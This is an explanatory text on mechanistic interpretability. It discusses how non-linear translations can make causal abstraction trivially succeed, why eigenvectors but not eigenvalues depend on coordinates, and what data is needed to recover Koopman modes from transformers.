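Causal abstraction, which tests whether matching interventions at two levels have matching effects, needs a translation between a network's activity and an algorithm's variables. Researchers usually allow only linear translations, such as rotating the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any translation that can be reversed. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task, provided that:

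- we could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can for texts;
- different inputs produce different states in every layer, so the network loses no information about the input;
- at every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with one to spare in each layer.

The XOR example shows why the proof works. We can number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and translate one layer's state into two new coordinates that both equal the input's number. The state for input 3, for example, becomes (3, 3). We can reverse this translation because each input produces a different state.

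An algorithm could store a and then compare it with b. The first coordinate determines a, which is 0 for inputs 1 and 2 and 1 for inputs 3 and 4. The second coordinate determines b. To test this algorithm, we run input 1 but copy the first coordinate from input 3, which gives (3, 1). The algorithm then has a = 1 and b = 0, so it predicts "yes".

No input produces (3, 1), so we can let it stand for any unused state of the real network from which the network answers "yes". If we do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, the algorithm passes every test. We could do this for any other algorithm too, because we used nothing about how the network computes XOR. The translation contains a table of the right answers, and the network only has to output them.

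The proof shows that such translations exist, but not that training would find one. Sutter and colleagues investigated this by training reversible neural networks to act as translations. One task was Geiger and colleagues' comparison of two pairs of objects. On a small network with random weights, the most complex translation scored over 80% for an algorithm that compares each pair separately.

They then tested indirect object identification, the task with sentences about Mary and John, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order in both halves of the sentence. With a non-linear translation, the algorithm scored 100% on untrained models of every size. They could also match it, less accurately, to the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.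 The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the algorithm's score was almost perfect at every stage.

An untrained model with random weights doesn't carry out this algorithm, so a high score with a flexible translation can't show that a trained model does. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover this result.

In the largest model, the score for linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. So when researchers are restricted to linear translations, the score is again related to what the model has learned.

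If we allow only linear translations, we have to assume the network stores its variables in a form they can find. In the network that compares pairs, linear translations scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the network no longer holds the two comparisons separately there. Non-linear translations scored almost perfectly in every layer. They may have found the comparisons in a less obvious form or computed them on their own, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They are inclined to trust the linear results for the sentence task but say they can't formally justify this. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task.

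In a further experiment, the learned translation scored poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, as we would expect if it had memorised facts about particular names. This suggests that testing on new names is a useful check. Testing on new sentences with familiar names is not enough, because the translations for untrained models worked on those.

### Which facts about modes are secure?

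Modes have their own version of this problem. Suppose a network follows the rule x(t+1) = Ax(t), and we describe its state in new coordinates, y = Tx, where T is any matrix with an inverse. Then

y(t+1) = TAx(t) = TAT⁻¹ y(t)

If v is a pattern with Av = λv, then TAT⁻¹(Tv) = λ(Tv), so the eigenvalue λ stays the same but the pattern changes from v to Tv.

For example, we can measure neuron 2 of the two-neuron network in units half as large, so that all its values double. The matrix becomes

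TWT⁻¹ = [[0.6, 0.15], [0.6, 0.6]]

Its eigenvalues are still 0.9 and 0.3, but its modes are now (1, 2) and (1, −2) instead of (1, 1) and (1, −1). These describe the same activity as before, but neuron 2 now seems to contribute twice as much as neuron 1 to the slow mode. The modes are also no longer at right angles, so the network has gone from normal to non-normal. Whether one neuron dominates a mode therefore depends on the units of measurement, but the slow mode keeps 90% of its strength at each step in either set of units.

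Eigenvalues are more secure partly because they contain less information. Two unconnected neurons that keep 0.9 and 0.3 of their own values also have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.3, so we can't tell from the eigenvalues alone whether the neurons are connected.

Patterns are also harder to estimate from data when two eigenvalues are close together. Compare

[[0.900, 0.001], [0.001, 0.900]] and [[0.901, 0], [0, 0.899]]

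Both matrices have the eigenvalues 0.901 and 0.899, and their entries differ by at most 0.001. But the first has the modes (1, 1) and (1, −1), while the second has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Measurement errors of 0.001 could therefore rotate the modes by 45 degrees.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, worked out how much data researchers need to recover each kind of fact from a transformer. They treat a layer as one step of a system and the output of its attention heads as an outside input. To the state they add non-linear measurements, as in the Koopman approach, and then fit a linear rule. With N measurements and M recorded samples, and leaving out several constants, their bounds are

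error in eigenvalues ≤ κ √(N/M)

error in patterns ≤ (κ²/Δ) √(N/M)

Here Δ is the smallest gap between two eigenvalues, and κ is 1 if the modes are at right angles and larger otherwise. Quadrupling the data halves both bounds, but a small gap makes the bound on the patterns very large. For GPT-2 Small, Dhor and Chen calculate that the guarantee for eigenvalues needs about 10 million samples and the one for patterns needs about 64 million billion. They used about 400,000, so neither guarantee applied.

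### Do transformers meet the conditions?

The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the model, and Dhor and Chen measured how well three trained transformers satisfy them.

| Condition | In trained transformers |
|---|---|
| The chosen measurements and the outside input determine the measurements' next values linearly | Only approximately, and more data doesn't remove the resulting error |
| The outside input varies in every direction | Mostly about 11 of 4,096 directions in Qwen3-8B, so Dhor and Chen kept only the 64 main ones |
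| The outside input is uncorrelated with the state | No: the largest correlations are 0.82 to 0.96 |
| Eigenvalues are well separated (needed for patterns) | Gaps are about 0.001 |

The correlation is a serious problem. A layer's attention heads compute their output partly from the state itself, so that output isn't really an outside input. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of this input that the state predicts, the eigenvalues shifted five to nine times as much as they differed between two halves of the data. The eigenvalues depend on whether researchers remove that part and on which measurements they include, though not on the coordinates.

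They also differ from layer to layer. A single rule for all the layers predicted new data 16–39% worse than separate rules did. This is another reason to be cautious about the single rule that Kayal and Dashti fitted to whole models.

Dhor and Chen tested whether the eigenvalues stabilize as the data grow by fitting the rule to separate halves of the data and comparing the results. In Qwen3-8B, four times as much data halved the disagreement, as the theory predicts. In GPT-2 Small, it reduced the disagreement by only about a third, and a set of random measurements did equally well. Agreement between halves shows only that an estimate is repeatable, because both halves share any error from the choice of measurements.

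A better test compared a mode with something that can be measured directly. The residual stream gets longer from layer to layer, and adding the logarithm of its length to the measurements produced a mode for this growth. The mode's eigenvalue in GPT-2 Small was 1.137, close to the measured growth of 1.111, and the match was similar in the other two models.

The modes were less useful for explaining behaviour. On the Mary and John task, removing eight modes reduced the margin for the right name by 25%, while removing eight principal components reduced it by 60%. The modes did do better than random directions. Dhor and Chen point out that the modes and principal components can't be the same in these models, because principal components are always at right angles to each other and the modes aren't. They conclude that what researchers can reliably identify differs from what they can easily read.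 They haven't yet tested whether the modes predict how the effect of a patch changes over later layers.

### Narrowing the choice

Some conflicts disappear if we treat explanations as equivalent when they predict the same result for every experiment. The two-neuron network with its original units and the version with doubled units are then one explanation written in two ways. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Anna's and Ben's circuits aren't equivalent by this standard, because they predict different results when we set h₁ to zero. Researchers would still have to agree on which experiments to include, since two explanations can make the same predictions for ordinary inputs but different predictions for ablations.

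Researchers can also limit how complicated a translation may be. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear one if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, they say, researchers may have to weigh a translation's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that. Their experiments suggest checking that the same translation method fails on an untrained model and that a translation learned on some names works on others.

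Researchers can also change the tool that produces the explanations. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts find substantially different features in the same model. Dhor and Chen attribute this to the training objective, which trains an autoencoder to reproduce one layer's activity but not to find features that predict the next layer's. Their theorem doesn't prove this explanation. It shows only that their guarantee doesn't cover such autoencoders. However, when they added a penalty for poor prediction of the next layer, the eigenvalues from two halves of the data differed by 41% less, and the features were just as sparse.

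Much of the conflict would also disappear if researchers claimed only what their tests support. A subnetwork that works by itself shows one way the network could produce the behaviour. A perfect score with an unrestricted translation shows that a layer contains enough information about the input, which is often true before training. A stable eigenvalue supports a claim about how fast some activity fades under a particular fitted rule, but not about which neurons carry that activity.
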